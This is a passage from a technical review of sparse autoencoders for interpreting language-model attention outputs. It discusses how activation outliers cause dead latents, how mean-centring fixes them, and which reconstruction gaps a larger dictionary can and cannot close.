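The new latents were about as interpretable as the standard ones. In a blind rating of 50 latents from each SAE, 31 of the new latents and 30 of the standard ones showed a clear pattern with at most two exceptions.

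### Outliers as another cause of dead latents

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace many dead latents to the mean of the activations instead of their rank. In some models, a few coordinates have large, nearly constant values on every token. If $\mu$ is the mean activation and $w_i$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, the latent receives

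$$w_i\cdot x=w_i\cdot\mu+w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

before its nonlinear step, with biases starting at zero. The first term is the same on every token. If it is strongly negative, the latent never fires, and if it is strongly positive, the latent fires on everything and crowds out the rest.

They measure the problem by $\gamma=\lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each coordinate. Under a Gaussian approximation, the share of latents that fire on none of 100,000 tokens at the start of training is $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This share is almost zero for $\gamma=1$, about 20% for $\gamma=5$ and close to half for very large $\gamma$. Many more latents are dead because they never reach the top $k$. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models,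 the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for latents that could never fire and 0.89 for those that could never reach the top $k$.

Subtracting the mean before training reduced the dead latents at initialisation from 83% to nearly zero in the protein model ESM3. The SAE trained on centred activations also recovered more biological concepts than an ordinary one with four times as many latents. This is a much larger benefit from live latents than Wang and colleagues found, so the contribution of revived latents is not always small.

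Attention outputs could have a high $\gamma$. Many heads attend mostly to the first token, and a layer whose heads mostly do this writes nearly the same vector on most tokens, which makes the mean large relative to the variation. Subspace initialisation might work partly by removing this offset, because it discards whatever part of each latent lies along the mean but outside the strongest directions of variation. Some evidence points against a high $\gamma$, however. Simon and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss doesn't revive latents at high $\gamma$, but at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the dead latents from 16,144 to 55. The language models they tested also allowed SAEs with no dead latents.

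The two explanations overlap in another way. Simon and colleagues found that a few layers, mostly in protein and genomic models, still had dead latents after centring because a few directions held most of the variance. Rescaling all directions to equal variance removed the dead latents. On attention outputs, this rescaling would also make the SAE give the weakest directions as much weight as the strongest. Training attention-output SAEs with centring alone, subspace initialisation alone and both together would separate the causes, but no one seems to have published that comparison.

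### Which gaps size can close

Rare tokens should benefit most from a larger dictionary. In the invented Zipf example, covering 59% of copied tokens took 450 copying latents, and covering 90% took about 16,000. A million live latents could represent every token in GPT-2's vocabulary in about twenty roles. Some support comes from the residual stream, where Engels and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which the frequency of an item, such as a chemical element or city, predicted whether SAEs learned a feature for it. A larger dictionary should therefore learn features for rarer names, though this has not been tested on attention outputs.

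Several things could limit this gain:

- Training data may be too short. In 800 million tokens, a name that attention copies once in 100 million tokens appears only about eight times.
- The usual count of dead latents penalises rare features. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of staying silent for a whole 10-million-token window. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on artificial data, found latents of this kind that counted as dead but still fired occasionally.
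- Extra latents may go elsewhere. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show in a theoretical model that features with several dimensions can absorb latents, so that an SAE learns far fewer features than it has latents. Whether real SAEs are in that regime is an open question.

Larger dictionaries also seem unlikely to help when a slightly longer feature vector hides a shorter one, because the SAEs in which Makelov and colleagues found this already had more latents than they needed. A direct test would repeat the John-and-Mary task with progressively wider attention SAEs for layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2 Small.

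Information gathered over long contexts is less likely to benefit from a larger dictionary, because the limit there is the number of active latents. The average over 128 tokens in the earlier example contained about 1,200 features. With one feature per latent, an SAE with 20 active latents can represent 20 of them, whether it has 16,000 latents or a million. A larger dictionary could also have latents for common pairs of features, but 1,000 features form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, so combinations would quickly fill even a very large dictionary. This is an inference, but the results for Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with it, since ten more active latents helped more than 16,000 revived ones.

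The evidence suggests that dictionary size changes little for signals that are always present. OpenAI's researchers found two position latents in GPT-2 Small that were the densest in every SAE they examined, whatever its size, and the cluster of very frequent latents in Gemma 2 9B also persisted. A dense signal needs only a few latents, so the difficulty lies in interpreting them and in how many active slots they use.

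A larger dictionary can describe position more finely within the range of positions in the training texts. For example, 256 latents for a previous-token head separated positions that 128 did not. Beyond that range, adding latents only means that more of them could fire wrongly, so longer training texts are the more promising remedy.

Part of the general reconstruction error also seems to persist as dictionaries grow, since the nonlinear error stayed nearly constant in the middle layers of Gemma 2. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated the total error for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it leveled off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would also remain in very large dictionaries. At other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as dictionaries grew.

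Better reconstruction in a single layer also improves circuits only slightly. Squared error is the square of the error vector's length, so lowering it by 5% shortens the vector by only about 2.5%. If every layer in a trace improves that much and nothing else changes, the accumulated error also shrinks by about 2.5%.

A larger dictionary can't recover the reasons a head attended where it did, because the head's output doesn't contain them. Changing the training target helps far more, as dictionaries of 2,400 entries trained on GPT-2 Small's attention patterns showed.
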